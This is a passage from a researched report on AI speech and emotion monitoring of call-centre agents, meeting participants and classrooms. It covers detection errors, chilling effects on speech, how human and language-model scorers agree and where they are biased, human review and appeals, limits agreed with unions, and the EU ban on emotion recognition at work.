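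Giving the models more context has had mixed results. When *MuSaG* added 15 seconds of surrounding speech, the best models fell to about the level of guessing. Qwen3-8B dropped from 83.3 to 45.6 on the full set of transcripts. The models may have failed to identify which sentence they were supposed to judge. Sun and colleagues instead supplied the preceding dialogue as text and kept the clip separate. Qwen3-Omni then ranked Mandarin clips correctly 77.4% of the time, up from 73.4%, and English clips 78.0%, up from 77.5%.

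For the heating company, a one-line note such as "third breakdown this winter" might therefore work better than three full transcripts. It would also show less of the customer's history to everyone who reads the score.

All these error rates come from television, written posts, synthetic calls and research recordings, so they can't be treated as the error rates of monitoring systems in daily use. Such errors do happen at work. The Korean software mistook the number 18 for a swear word, and the empathy alert went off when people laughed about a birth, but these two cases don't show how often such errors occur.

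### A class reads a novel aloud

Suppose a school records lessons and searches the transcripts for slurs, and a class is reading aloud from *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, whose characters use a racial slur freely. The speech recogniser misses some of the slurs because it is less accurate on young voices. Pupils read a paragraph each, so the speaker changes every minute or so, and one microphone covers the whole room. Speaker labels tend to be wrong in these conditions, so some of the slurs end up on the record of a pupil who was sitting quietly.

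A phrase list raises an alert for every slur it finds, including one read aloud from a book. If the software also judges emotion from the voice, it may flag the best readers most often, because a pupil who puts real anger into an angry character's lines is doing what the actors in many training recordings did. A language model that has the whole lesson would probably recognise a reading, particularly if the teacher began with "Turn to chapter six", but some models receive only the flagged sentence and lack that context.

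When a class discusses a chapter containing a word on the monitoring system's phrase list, one pupil might say the word while asking why the author chose it, and another might mutter it at a classmate. The system treats both uses alike. If the school has exempted the lesson to stop false alarms, it will miss the insult, which needed a response.

The school could do better by having software compare the transcript with the published chapter and set aside whatever matches, leaving the discussion and the muttering for the teacher to check. Speech recognition errors would leave some of the reading unmatched, but the teacher could check those passages in a few minutes. The method still fails if a pupil reaches the slur, looks up at the only Black pupil in the room and reads it to him, because the words match the book and only the people in the room know what happened.

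## Do people speak differently when software listens?

A teacher who learns that reading *Huckleberry Finn* aloud sets off thirty alerts may choose a different novel next year. The alerts would stop, and nothing in the school's records would show that the software had changed what the class read. Chilling effects like this are hard to measure because there is usually no record of what people chose not to say.

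People's stated worries about recording don't establish that they speak differently when software listens. Some who tell a survey that recording makes them cautious may talk exactly as before, while others who say they don't mind may have stopped mentioning pay near the microphone. Better evidence would compare what people say when the software is listening with what similar people say when it isn't, but counting unrecorded talk usually means recording it. An employer could avoid this problem by sending a human note-taker to 40 team meetings, switching on a meeting assistant in 20 of them at random, and comparing the number of objections people raise with and without it. The note-taker might make everyone a little more careful, but would do so in both sets of meetings.

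Some changes in how people speak would be improvements. *Who Is in the Room?* (2026), a paper on AI recording in children's emergency care, raises the question of whether such a system captures authentic practice or "performative compliance". A doctor who explains a procedure more carefully because of the microphone may be performing, but the parents still get a better explanation.

### Central bankers who learned they were on the record

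The best measurements come from an unplanned disclosure at the US central bank and don't involve AI. The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help prepare the minutes. Members believed that staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993 the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that the bank had transcribed the tapes before erasing them and had kept the transcripts. The bank soon agreed to publish them, with a five-year delay for new meetings. Researchers therefore have detailed records from before and after members knew that outsiders would read their words.

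Greenspan had warned Congress that publishing meeting transcripts would leave "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, tested this by following the 19 members serving at the time of the change, over the four years before and the four years after it. In the part of the meeting where members debate policy, each made 15.7% fewer statements and asked 29.4% fewer questions, a drop from about 1.4 questions per meeting to 1.0. But they spoke 30% more words and quoted 45% more figures, which suggests that prepared speeches had replaced some of the back-and-forth.

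Publication may not explain all of the drop. After 1993 the bank began to edit the transcripts lightly, which could have removed short interjections, and the economy the members were discussing had also changed. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newer members with experienced ones at the same meetings, since the editing and the economy should have affected both. Newer members had more of a reputation to make, and once they knew about publication, they interjected less in the policy debate than experienced members did and covered a narrower range of topics. They also used less of the language that tends to go with dissent, although the researchers inferred this from the topics members raised and found no significant change for the committee as a whole.

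The newer members also used more figures and covered more topics in the earlier discussion of the economy, which people prepare for. Their colleagues, particularly Greenspan, became more likely to take up the topics they raised. Hansen and colleagues conclude that better preparation mattered at least as much as conformity. Woolley and Gardner, in *The effect of "sunshine" on policy deliberation*, studied the same change and found no independent effect on how much members used reasoned argument.

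Some disagreement may have moved outside the meeting, where Calomiris (2020) argues that members negotiate embarrassing differences. The committee's governors, who work at the central bank's headquarters, voted against the majority about 5.5 times a year from 1957 to 1993, and then only four times in the next twenty years. But the presidents of the regional banks, who sat in the same meetings, still dissented 3.6 times a year, down from 4.6, so publication can't fully explain why the governors almost stopped dissenting.

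The Federal Reserve's policy committee taped its meetings both before and after 1993, but members' expectations about who would learn what they had said changed that year. The same could happen in an office. A team might talk freely in front of a meeting assistant for a year, then stop when somebody finds out that a manager has been searching the transcripts. The effect at work could well be larger, because central bankers are an unusual group with public reputations and secure positions. A junior employee whose boss can read the transcript tomorrow has more to fear than a governor whose words come out in five years.

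### Is a software listener worse than a human one?

In *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, Schlund and Zitek (2024) had 157 students invent theme parks in groups on Zoom. They assigned the listener at random, telling students that either a research assistant or an AI would monitor and evaluate them. The "AI" was just a Zoom account named "AI Technology Feed". After three minutes, every group received a message that it wasn't coming up with enough ideas. Each student then spent five minutes alone, listing attractions for one part of a park. Students who believed an AI was monitoring them produced 6.1 ideas on average, compared with 8.4 for those with the assistant. When asked for feedback on the study, 31% of the AI group and 7% of the other group criticised the monitoring.

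In the first experiment, the assistant entered the virtual room and spoke, whereas the AI account sent text. In a second experiment, with 117 people, both kinds of observer stayed in the room without video and sent the same kind of written message. The gap narrowed but remained, at 6.2 ideas versus 7.7.

People react to the belief that software is judging them, even when no software is. It is less clear whether the AI made students less forthcoming. Neither experiment included an unmonitored group, so the gap could have arisen because the AI held students back, because the human observer encouraged them, or both. People also have little reason to hide an idea for a fairground ride. The second group of students also felt less free under the AI, but that feeling didn't predict how many ideas they had, and the cause of the gap remains unknown.

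Five experiments in *Humans judge, algorithms nudge* (Raveendhran and Fast, 2021) suggest the opposite. People accepted tracking more readily when only software did it, because they expected less judgment. Schlund and Zitek suggest that the purpose of the tracking explains the difference. They asked 814 people to imagine selling by phone for a company that analysed a sample of their calls, and then to rate from 1 to 7 how much they would want to quit.

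| Who analyses the calls | To evaluate the worker | To help the worker develop |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm | 5.20 | 4.34 |
| A person | 4.92 | 4.55 |

When the purpose was evaluation, replacing the person with an algorithm raised the wish to quit by 0.28 points, which could be due to chance. Changing the algorithm's purpose from evaluation to development lowered that wish by 0.86 points, about three times as much. An employer worried about how workers will react should therefore probably think more about the purpose of the scores than about whether a person or an algorithm produces them.

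However, the participants only imagined having the job, and were paid 60 cents to do so. Real agents would soon learn whether their "development" scores were used in pay reviews. In most call centres, they would also lose the comfort of having no human judge, because a supervisor can open the dashboard.

### Stress, satisfaction and performance

Studies of real workplaces rarely count the words people say. They mostly measure how people feel and how well they work under electronic performance monitoring in general, which includes far more than speech. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance*, pooled 70 samples. In the table, a correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

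| Outcome | Samples | People | Correlation with monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | 3,258 | −0.10 |
| Stress | 34 | 8,194 | 0.11 |
| Performance | 32 | 9,497 | −0.01 |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as deliberately working slowly | 11 | 2,815 | 0.09 |

The harms are small on average. If an employer monitored half its staff, a correlation of 0.11 between monitoring and stress would mean that a randomly chosen monitored worker was more stressed than a randomly chosen unmonitored one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if monitoring made no difference. The performance result is a bigger problem for employers, because performance is the main reason they give for monitoring. The margin of error allows for at most a tiny average benefit.

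Monitoring had no relationship with stress in laboratory studies, but a correlation of 0.16 in real workplaces. Where the monitoring system gave workers feedback, the correlation with stress was 0.27, compared with −0.02 where it didn't, and satisfaction was also lower. This matters for speech analytics because vendors sell feedback as coaching. However, the finding about feedback is based on few studies, and employers that build feedback into their monitoring may be stricter in other ways.

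A meta-analysis that Ravid, White and colleagues published in 2022 pooled 94 samples with 23,461 people. It found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, and it found more stress among monitored workers whatever form the monitoring took. Workers had better attitudes where employers monitored more openly and less invasively. An early version, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (2020), came to similar conclusions and also reported that monitoring without an explicit purpose was not associated with any gain in performance.

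Half of the studies Siegel and colleagues pooled date from 2009 or earlier, when software could not score every call. Few of the studies measured speech itself. An agent who has replaced friendly conversation with approved phrases may be just as productive as before, and would look unaffected in a table like the one above.

Studies of phone work have had mixed results. Jeske and Santuzzi (2015), in *Monitoring what and how*, surveyed 190 student workers and found lower job satisfaction and commitment among those under close monitoring, which included phone recording. Bhave (2014), in *The Invisible Eye?*, found that employees had higher call-quality scores when they were assessed more often. Frequent assessment may have improved their calls. But if a quality form rewards set phrases, agents who learn those phrases will also score higher, and only the customers could say whether the calls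 had improved.

### Sounding cheerful, and complaining elsewhere

Interviews can show how people change their speech, but not how many people do. For *Emotion AI at Work*, Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (2023) interviewed 15 American workers, six of whom knew their employers used software to infer emotions. The researchers recruited people who knew of some monitoring at work, and didn't mention emotion software so that they wouldn't attract only those who already objected to it.

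A customer service worker said that when the software rated agents as not "perky enough", they got a whispered prompt: "Hey, we need you to smile more, you got this!" Another employer analysed a teacher's voice and face during online lessons and used the results to assess her performance. The teacher said she lowered her tone and controlled her expression so that the software wouldn't reveal what she thought of an automated lesson plan. Her employer had warned teachers that they might not be rehired if they didn't express themselves "the right way".

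The teacher used the practised voice partly to keep her opinion of the lesson plan private. An employer who read her scores might have concluded that she liked the plan, and would have missed a useful warning if it was bad. This could happen even if the software was inaccurate, because she only had to believe that it might detect her disapproval and that her job might depend on the result.

A man at a call centre that analysed webcam recordings said that everyone complained about the system, but only in person, where the company couldn't record them. His boss sometimes overheard and stayed neutral. This is the clearest account of self-censorship in the study, though workers moved their complaints to unrecorded conversations rather than dropping them, much as Calomiris describes for the central bank. Agents who work from home have no similar way to avoid being recorded unless they use their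 own phones.

*I, Robot?* (2025) includes the diary of a person who speaks through a device that stored their messages during the study. Within two weeks, the writer was avoiding certain words and phrases. When they wanted to complain to a friend about a neighbour, they went back to an old notes app that didn't keep such a log. One diary proves little about anyone else, but it records an actual change in how someone communicated, while most surveys record only how people feel.

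If talk often moves in this way, a count of remarks in the transcripts will overstate how much speech has disappeared. It will also miss the harm to employees who are left out. Conversations about pay, or about whether to join a union, often begin as asides between people who don't yet know each other's views. Two friends can carry on such a conversation in the car park, but a new employee may never hear the first remark. None of these studies shows by direct count whether monitoring reduces this kind of talk, some of which the law protects.

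Monitoring can also make people say more than they want to. A healthcare aide told Roemmich and colleagues about a pregnant coworker whose employer thought she wasn't warm enough with patients. The coworker had not yet told her employer she was pregnant, but felt forced to do so to explain what the software had picked up. She eventually left the job.

Larger surveys mostly ask people to predict their own behaviour. In work by Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues, people expected either to conform to emotion monitoring, for example through emotional labour, or to refuse it, for example by quitting. Conforming is probably much more common in practice, because quitting is expensive and easier to predict than to do. *Emotion AI will not fix workplace*, from the University of Michigan School of Information, reports that one-third of respondents saw no benefit to themselves in the scenarios they read.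 Workers also said that trying to make the system read them favourably was distracting.

### Meetings with a notetaker

Companies that sell meeting assistants have enough recordings to measure speech directly, but none of meetings without an assistant. Read AI's *With AI in Meetings, Women Speak Up 9% More Than Men* (2026) presents its figure as a sign that AI redistributes power. The 9% compares women with men in meetings where the AI was present, adjusted for how many of each attended. Women may have spoken 9% more than men, or 15% more, before the software arrived. Fortune's *AI notetakers are creating HR nightmares* (2026) adds, from the same research, that ordinary staff spoke nearly as much as managers. That finding also needs a comparison with unrecorded meetings.

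The opposing worry, that recording has a chilling effect, is just as poorly measured. Harrison and Macchiarella (2026), in *Global Effects of Recording Online Meetings*, write that some qualitative studies suggest such an effect, but they don't name any. They expect junior staff in hierarchical cultures to say less because their words become permanent and attributable, and people speaking a second language to rely more on prepared statements. Both effects are plausible, though a difficult audience could also lead second-language speakers to rely on prepared statements in a meeting that isn't recorded.

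In Barry's *When AI Attends Every Meeting, What Effect Does it Have?*, an executive at a communications firm says that workers learn which keywords get a remark into the AI summary and use them on purpose. An employee might announce "a key decision" that the group had already made last week. Colleagues in the room would probably recognize the tactic, but a manager who reads only the summary would give the employee credit. The article has no measurements, but an employer could check by counting such phrases before and after staff learned how the summaries worked.

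Many workers don't know whether they are being recorded. KEYT's *AI notetakers have sat in on 1 in 3 US workers' meetings* (2026) reports a July 2026 survey of 500 American workers, commissioned by a law firm. Of those surveyed, 33.4% had been in a meeting with an AI notetaker, and another 22.4% couldn't say whether one had recorded them. Among those who had met with a notetaker, 34.7% said somebody always asked permission first. Secret recording can't make people more guarded if they don't suspect it, but people who are unsure may speak carefully in every meeting, even unrecorded ones. A visible notice that recording has stopped might encourage open discussion more than a notice that it has begun.

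### Classrooms that always listen

Evidence from schools is weaker still. In *The 'Always Listening' AI Classroom*, Neil Selwyn predicts that some pupils and teachers will speak more slowly and hide regional accents so that transcription software can follow them. Others will parrot phrases that the software counts as evidence of learning, such as "I conclude", and teachers may add "I feel" and "sorry" throughout a lesson to raise their sentiment scores. Pupils who want to escape notice will use slang that the software can't interpret.

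Selwyn, an education researcher at Monash University in Australia, offers these as predictions and gives no data. Parts of them already have some support. Speakers of less-represented dialects change how they talk to voice software, and some of the online tutors who got automatic feedback adopted the exact wording the system rewarded. Those tutors were volunteers who received private advice, so pupils whose marks depended on the software would have a stronger reason to learn the phrases it rewards. The prediction about slang is untested and would be hard to test with transcripts, since they would garble any slang that worked.

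Surveys show that many students hold back in class even without monitoring software. For Heterodox Academy's *Self-Censorship in the Classroom Harms Student Learning*, researchers asked over 1,500 American college students how reluctant they were to share their views on various topics in class. The organisation, which campaigns for open debate in universities, reports that students are reluctant to express dissenting views, particularly on controversial subjects. A school that ran such a survey after installing microphones would find many reluctant pupils and might wrongly blame the microphones.

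Classmates can also record each other. In a Bloomberg opinion column, several law students said the risk of screenshots and recordings in online classes made people less willing to take controversial positions, even for the sake of argument. They were afraid of being recorded by classmates, so a promise from the university to delete its own recordings would not have reassured them.

A school could test fairly cheaply how recording affects class discussion. It could choose 20 classes that debate a contested subject every week, record each class in alternate weeks, and tell pupils each time whether the recorder was on. An observer would count how many pupils spoke and how many disagreed with the teacher. Pupils might stay cautious in the unrecorded weeks too, because they had learned that the school was interested in their talk, which would make the test understate the effect. Including a few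 classes that the school never records would help.

### When people mind less

People sometimes forget they are being recorded. Fortune describes meetings in which some employees leave while the AI assistant stays on the call. Those who remain gossip or make disparaging remarks about colleagues, and the assistant then emails the transcript to the whole team. Joe Lazzarotti, an employment lawyer, says such cases cause "some of the most excruciating problems". They are fairly good evidence that the speakers weren't holding back, though the team will probably be more careful around notetakers afterward.

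It is harder to say whether people get used to monitoring in general. In the speech-device user's diary, self-censorship grew over the first two weeks. Hansen and colleagues averaged their results over four years, so these can't show whether the central bankers relaxed after a while. Siegel and colleagues found more stress in workplaces than among laboratory volunteers monitored for an hour, the reverse of what one might expect if workers got used to monitoring. But workers have more at stake, which could outweigh any habituation.

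Agents may welcome a recording when a customer is abusive, because it supports their account of the call. The South Korean call manager that warns abusive callers and hangs up offers more direct protection. Agents with such protection might speak more freely, for example by refusing an unreasonable demand. A study that measured only silence would miss this. Agents could still dislike having the same recording scored for empathy.

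People seem to care about limits on what their employer can do with a recording. *AutoMeet* (2025) describes a tool that writes meeting minutes for automotive engineers. In a survey, engineers answered whether they would agree to recording if the tool deleted the audio after processing and nobody used it for anything else. On a scale from 1 (yes) to 4 (no), the 41 replies averaged 1.59, and the most common answer was yes. Twelve people gave confidential or personal information as a reason against recording, and four said recording would inhibit open discussion and creative ideas. The engineers were agreeing to recording under strict conditions, so their replies are weak evidence of how people would respond to software that keeps everything.

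Agents in British call centres also seemed less negative about scoring where they could challenge a score more easily. In *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance*, van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025) surveyed 435 European online workers three times. They argue that whether people comply, change their behaviour or resist depends partly on how far they think the system strips their work of its context. An agent who once lost marks for quoting a customer might reasonably stop quoting customers. The agent might start quoting them again where it is useful if shown that a person listens to the whole exchange before a score counts.

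It is too early to conclude that a kind purpose solves the problem. Siegel and colleagues wanted to compare monitoring that helps employees develop with monitoring that serves the organisation, but found too few studies to compare their effects on stress or satisfaction. Much of the support for the idea therefore comes from studies that asked people to imagine a job. Employers can also change the purpose later, and staff who have seen this happen may be less likely to trust the next promise.

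### What studies of internet surveillance can't settle

Much of the research on chilling effects is about governments watching the internet. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) cites one of the best-known examples, Jonathon Penney's 2016 study of Wikipedia. Penney found that people viewed terrorism-related articles less after the June 2013 revelations about US government surveillance. This is better evidence than a survey of people's worries because it measures what readers did.

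The effect of feared state surveillance on what people read can't be converted into an estimate for a call centre or a classroom. A reader can easily skip an article without anyone noticing, while a call-centre agent has to keep talking to the customer. Readers feared a remote chance of attention from the state, whereas an agent may be certain that software scores every call, but the likely penalty is a smaller bonus. The effect at work could be stronger because the monitoring is more certain, or weaker because the penalty is milder.

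Speech differs from reading, too, because other people already hear it. People hold back in front of colleagues, customers and teachers whether or not a microphone is on, so a study has to separate the software's effect from the effect of everyone else in the room. This problem hardly arises when someone reads Wikipedia alone. Total page views also don't show whether a few people stopped reading altogether or many read slightly less. That difference would matter a great deal in a workplace, where a team's only dissenter can stop speaking up while the total number of remarks barely changes.

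## Can testing and human review catch the mistakes?

A handful of calls is a poor basis for judging anyone, but scoring more of them removes only the errors that come from chance, and any consistent bias in the scoring remains. Vendors say scoring every call is fairer than sampling a few. Webex's *Building Trust in AI Agents* says evaluating all interactions will help "eliminate bias", and McKinsey's *AI mastery in customer care* says human bias may distort the few reviews that people do by hand.

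### What more calls can and can't fix

Suppose two agents both deserve an average of 80 out of 100, and the scores of their individual calls vary around that average with a standard deviation of 15 points. The standard error, which measures how far an average is likely to stray by chance, shrinks as the number of calls grows:

Standard error = 15 / √(number of calls)

5 calls: 15 / √5 ≈ 6.7 points

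400 calls: 15 / √400 = 0.75 points

Now suppose one agent deserves an average score of 80, but the software takes four points off each of her calls because of her accent. Her expected score is 76 whether the software marks five calls or 400. With five calls, a sensible manager would know that the result could easily be ten points out. With 400, the usual margin of error gives a range of about 74.5 to 77.5, so the score looks precise even though the range excludes the 80 she deserves.

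Scoring every call also makes the penalty harder to escape. If the software scored only five calls per agent each month, the penalized agent would still outscore her equally good colleague by luck in about one month out of three. With 400 calls each, she would score lower almost every month.

The vendors still have a point, because her full score would be about four points out, while the average of five calls marked by an unbiased supervisor would typically be 6.7 points out. But the supervisor's typical error would fall to 3.9 points by the third month, after 15 calls, and to 1.9 points after a year and 60 calls, while the software would still be about four points out. Real supervisors have biases too, so the comparison depends on how well they mark.

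### How closely do human markers agree?

Danieli, Balamurali and colleagues, in *Summarizing Behaviour*, had eight professional quality supervisors mark real calls as pass, fail or not applicable. Three of them marked 288 calls to the Paris public transport authority. The researchers used kappa to measure agreement, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Question about the French calls | Kappa |
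|---|---|
| Did the agent follow the opening procedure? | 1.00 |
| Did the agent give reasons for any wait? | 0.90 |
| Was the agent polite and proactive? | 0.65 |
| Did the agent listen actively and ask relevant questions? | 0.08 |
| Did the agent use positive words? | −0.13 |

Kappa can be low when nearly every call passes, even if supervisors mostly agree. That may partly explain the result for listening, where the majority passed 268 of the 288 calls. The majority passed only 154 calls for positive words, so the supervisors really did disagree there. Agreement was even lower on a set of Italian calls.

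Two markers also marked 60 calls a second time, up to three months later, and mostly repeated their own answers. Repeated answers are more likely when most are a pass, but the result fits a familiar complaint that the mark depends on who is listening. *Call Calibration*, archived American government guidance, warns that a team may need hours of discussion and practice before its members score a call uniformly. If software applied the same standard to everyone, agents' marks would at least not depend on whether their supervisor was strict or lenient.

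### How closely does AI agree with them?

Mayilvaghanan and colleagues ran 18 language models on 3,000 real calls, using 30 checklist questions. The models matched the human answers 82% of the time on average, ranging from 66% to 94%. Half the correct answers were Yes and half No, so 82% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.64. That is close to the French supervisors' agreement about politeness, though the questions and calls were different.

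A good overall figure can hide poor agreement on what a manager wants to know. *I Code or AI Code* (Fong, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5 with trained raters on 71 observations of kindergarten lessons in Hong Kong. GPT-5 read transcripts and scored each observation from 1 to 7 on ten scales, such as the warmth of the classroom and the quality of the teacher's feedback. Conditions were favourable, since people had typed the transcripts and the researchers had picked recordings with clear speech. The weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.68. The human raters' figures ranged from 0.67 to 0.86.

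Within each scale, however, the correlation between GPT-5's scores and the raters' ranged from 0.03 for productivity to 0.44 for positive climate. Pooling the scales produces higher agreement because some scales get high marks in almost every lesson and others get low ones. The raters averaged 7.0 for the absence of negativity and 2.4 for developing concepts, and GPT-5 averaged 5.9 and 2.8. Judging by the published averages, the pooled kappa would probably still have been nearly 0.6 if each lesson had been given another lesson's GPT-5 scores. The within-scale correlations are therefore more useful to a principal who wants to find the teachers who need help. Fong and colleagues recommend such scores for preliminary screening and for teachers' own reflection, but advise against using them for high-stakes evaluation.

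The software does better in other comparisons. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), expert raters of conversations about conflict resolution and project management agreed only moderately (kappa 0.45–0.64) even after several rounds of practice, and a language model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. *CLARA* (2026), a tool for assessing how well people collaborate, gave scores that differed from the human average by 8.8 points out of 100, while individual human raters differed from each other by 10.3. Part of that advantage arises because an average is less erratic than a single rater's scores. The model's scores also varied less than the humans' on most scales. Avoiding extreme scores makes large errors rare, but it also makes it harder to identify the best and worst performers.

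Asking several models for a second opinion helps less than one might expect, because models that share a mistake will also agree about it. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) gave 16 models transcripts of maths lessons in American primary schools. The models' ratings resembled each other more than they resembled those of trained experts, who had watched videos of the lessons. Hardy and Kim also had estimates of how much each teacher's pupils had learned over the year, compared with what their earlier results predicted. Models whose ratings were closer to the experts' were no better at matching these learning gains, and were often worse. Counting only the cases in which all three models in a group agreed frequently made the match worse still. However, estimates of learning gains are noisy, and some of the models are old.

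Agreement between human reviewers doesn't prove that their labels are good. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), the labels people gave to the same messages overlapped more with each other (0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1) than with language models' labels (about 0.30). That gap doesn't show whose labels were better, so an expert also checked them blind.

### A test on the employer's own calls

An employer can't rely on a vendor's average error rate, because errors vary so much with accents, products and microphones. It needs to test the system on recordings of its own agents on ordinary shifts, including calls with bad lines and angry customers, and see the results for each group of speakers separately.

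When testing for accent bias, the number of people in each group matters more than the number of calls. Suppose the software's error varies between agents for reasons unrelated to accent, with a standard deviation of five points. If an employer compares four Scottish agents with four English ones, the standard error of the gap is 5 × √(2/4), or about 3.5 points, even if each agent takes thousands of calls. A real four-point penalty could easily be mistaken for chance. With 25 agents in each group, the standard error falls to 1.4 points, and the employer would probably detect the penalty. Few employers have 25 Scottish agents, so vendors would have to pool results from several clients.

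People should mark a random sample of the calls from the audio, without seeing the software's answers or each other's. They will still hear the speakers' accents, so the panel should include people who speak the dialects concerned. Someone also has to settle sharp disagreements between markers. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026), which covered 242 retail and telecoms conversations with automated agents, a fourth, senior annotator did this, because a simple majority vote among the other three might have overruled a good objection.

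The same study reports ratios of average human scores to average AI scores. An employer should also ask for a call-by-call comparison, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average. If the software gave half the agents ten points too many and the other half ten too few, the ratio would still be 1.

The final test of a monitoring system needs calls that nobody used to set it up. In *Investigation of the Inter-Rater Reliability between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, Borse, Subramaniam and Rebello (2025) coded students' group discussions for four themes and reached a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) above 0.6 on three of them, after optimising the prompts and settings. If an employer rewords its scoring form until the system's scores match human reviewers' scores on 50 calls, the scores may match less well on the next 50.

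A cheaper check does not require people to score the conversations. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues changed details that should not affect an agent's score and counted how often the Yes or No answer changed.

| What changed | Answers that changed, average of 18 models |
|---|---|
| Nothing (same transcript again) | 3.8% |
| Agent's name, to suggest another ethnicity | 6.0% |
| Name plus cues in the agent's speech, such as a few Spanish words | 9.7% |
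| Record of the agent's past scores | 9.0% |
| Notes from the agent's earlier coaching | 16.4% |

These figures measure how unstable the verdicts are, but not which group the changes disadvantage. Scoring the same call twice would not have revealed the problem. Claude 3.5 Haiku always gave identical answers when the transcript was unchanged, but changed 10.6% of them when an irrelevant detail changed. The researchers also instructed eight models to be fair, which reduced the changes by one to four percentage points in seven of them and did not help the eighth.

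The result for coaching notes suggests that employers could easily improve monitoring by keeping an agent's history out of what the model reads. If a note that an agent "needs more empathy" makes the model more likely to find too little empathy in the next call, one bad month can make later months look worse.

### What do human reviewers check?

Even an accurate system can give a reviewer a lot of work. Suppose an agent takes 400 calls a month and should pass a certain question on 380 of them. Suppose also that the software is right 94% of the time, like the best model in the tests by Mayilvaghanan and colleagues, whether the agent deserves a pass or a fail. It would correctly fail about 19 calls and wrongly fail about 23, so more than half of the agent's fails would be mistakes. If calls last six minutes, a reviewer would need over four hours to listen to all 42 failed calls and check one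 question for one agent.

Vendors offer to speed up human review. Level AI sells software that suggests answers to the reviewer, with reasons and timestamps, and advertises reviews six times as fast. A timestamp can take the reviewer straight to the right moment, but someone who reviews a six-minute call in one minute hears very little of it, and the software has chosen which part. If the software missed a required warning that the agent gave elsewhere in the call, the reviewer will probably miss it too.

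People also tend to accept a computer's suggestions without checking them properly. Researchers have documented this habit, known as automation bias, in aviation and medicine. An employer could measure it by planting wrong answers in 100 forms, showing them to half of its reviewers, and giving the other half blank forms for the same calls. If the first group approves most of the planted mistakes, the human review adds little.

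Reviewers need the audio as well as the transcript. A reviewer who has only the transcript will read that the heating agent said "I didn't book in the engineer today" and will uphold the lost mark, however careful they are. Reviewers should also check some calls that passed, since agents have no reason to appeal when they are given marks they didn't earn.

### Do appeals work?

According to Kaizo's *Why Some Agents Actually Prefer Being Scored by AI*, agents complain most loudly that they cannot dispute a score and that nobody, including their supervisor, can explain it. Some say the software marked them down for leaving out phrases they had in fact said. Others prefer software because its scores are consistent and unaffected by personal grudges. This is weak evidence because Kaizo sells scoring software, but the interviews in British call centres had similar findings.

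Neither source reports how many appeals succeed, and a success rate would be hard to interpret. If managers overturn 5% of disputed scores, the software may be very accurate, or the managers may be deferring to it. To find out which, the employer could have someone re-score a sample of rejected appeals from the audio, without knowing the original score or the outcome of the appeal.

An appeal also works only when the agent can point to a mistake. An agent who loses four points on every call because of her accent may never find one call whose score is obviously wrong. She sees only that she keeps coming second, and she would need the scores of other people with her accent to find out why. The employer has those scores, so the employer, or a union with access to the data, has to do the testing by group.

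Complete records can make dismissals harder to contest. In *Angry callers, complex calls* (Isaacs, 2026), Sean O'Brady, who studies call-centre unions at McMaster University in Canada, describes managers who search AI transcripts for every error by an employee they want to dismiss. The employee may have complained about conditions or taken a lot of leave. Even top performers make mistakes, so a manager can produce such evidence against anyone. O'Brady says arbitrators often don't see the evidence as targeted.

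If an agent takes 800 calls a month and makes a real mistake in one out of every hundred, a search of a year's transcripts will find 96 mistakes. If the same search finds 90, 104 and 97 for three colleagues, the agent's total is ordinary, however bad it looks alone. An arbitrator could reasonably ask for that comparison before accepting the list of mistakes.

### Limits on who sees the scores

Some employers and unions limit the harm a wrong score can do, which is often easier than making every score right. The Utah trial of TeachFX showed that feedback can work when only the teacher reads it. But the trial had no comparison group whose principals also read the reports, so it can't show whether privacy made a difference.

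Call centres can do something similar by reporting only team results. O'Brady and colleagues examined cases in Germany and Italy where employers could monitor only teams, and found that managers often accept this because it encourages professionalism and reduces the costs of unhealthy work. If software takes four points off the scores of two people in a team of ten, the team's average falls by 0.8 points and neither person stands out. However, the manager can no longer see from the dashboard who needs training, and would have to listen to some calls to find out. Teams also need to be large and fairly stable, or the manager can work out individual scores, as in the restaurant example with three workers.

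Deleting recordings quickly stops a manager from searching through a year of calls, but it can also destroy the evidence an agent needs for an appeal. A reasonable compromise would be to delete recordings and their transcripts once the deadline for appeals has passed, say after 30 days, but keep disputed calls until the dispute is settled. There is little evidence on how short retention affects behaviour, since the automotive engineers were only answering a survey.

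Union agreements can make such limits binding. O'Brady describes agreements that restrict monitoring or stop some managers from using performance data to discipline workers, and one that bans the use of keyword searches to track calls. O'Brady also cites survey evidence that customers get better service where agents have some autonomy and don't fear punishment. However, companies that agree to such terms may also treat their staff better in other ways, which could explain the better service, and nobody has isolated the effect of a ban on keyword searches.

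British education unions are at an earlier stage. The TUC's *Lessons from education unions building power on AI* describes how nine unions met monthly from September 2025 to April 2026. They produced a joint statement calling for educators to have a say in decisions about AI, and several appointed staff to lead on AI, but they did not agree on a full common approach to bargaining. A school that wants to record lessons this year will therefore probably have to negotiate its own terms. Those terms should give staff representatives access to the log of who opened or searched each transcript, because without it they could not check a school's claim that nobody had done so.

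## What do European and British law allow?

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union has banned the sale, introduction and use of AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and educational institutions. The ban is in Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and exempts only systems intended "for medical or safety reasons". Other speech monitoring is legal if it complies with data protection law, and from December 2027 much of it will also have to meet the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Britain has no equivalent ban.

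### Voices and transcripts

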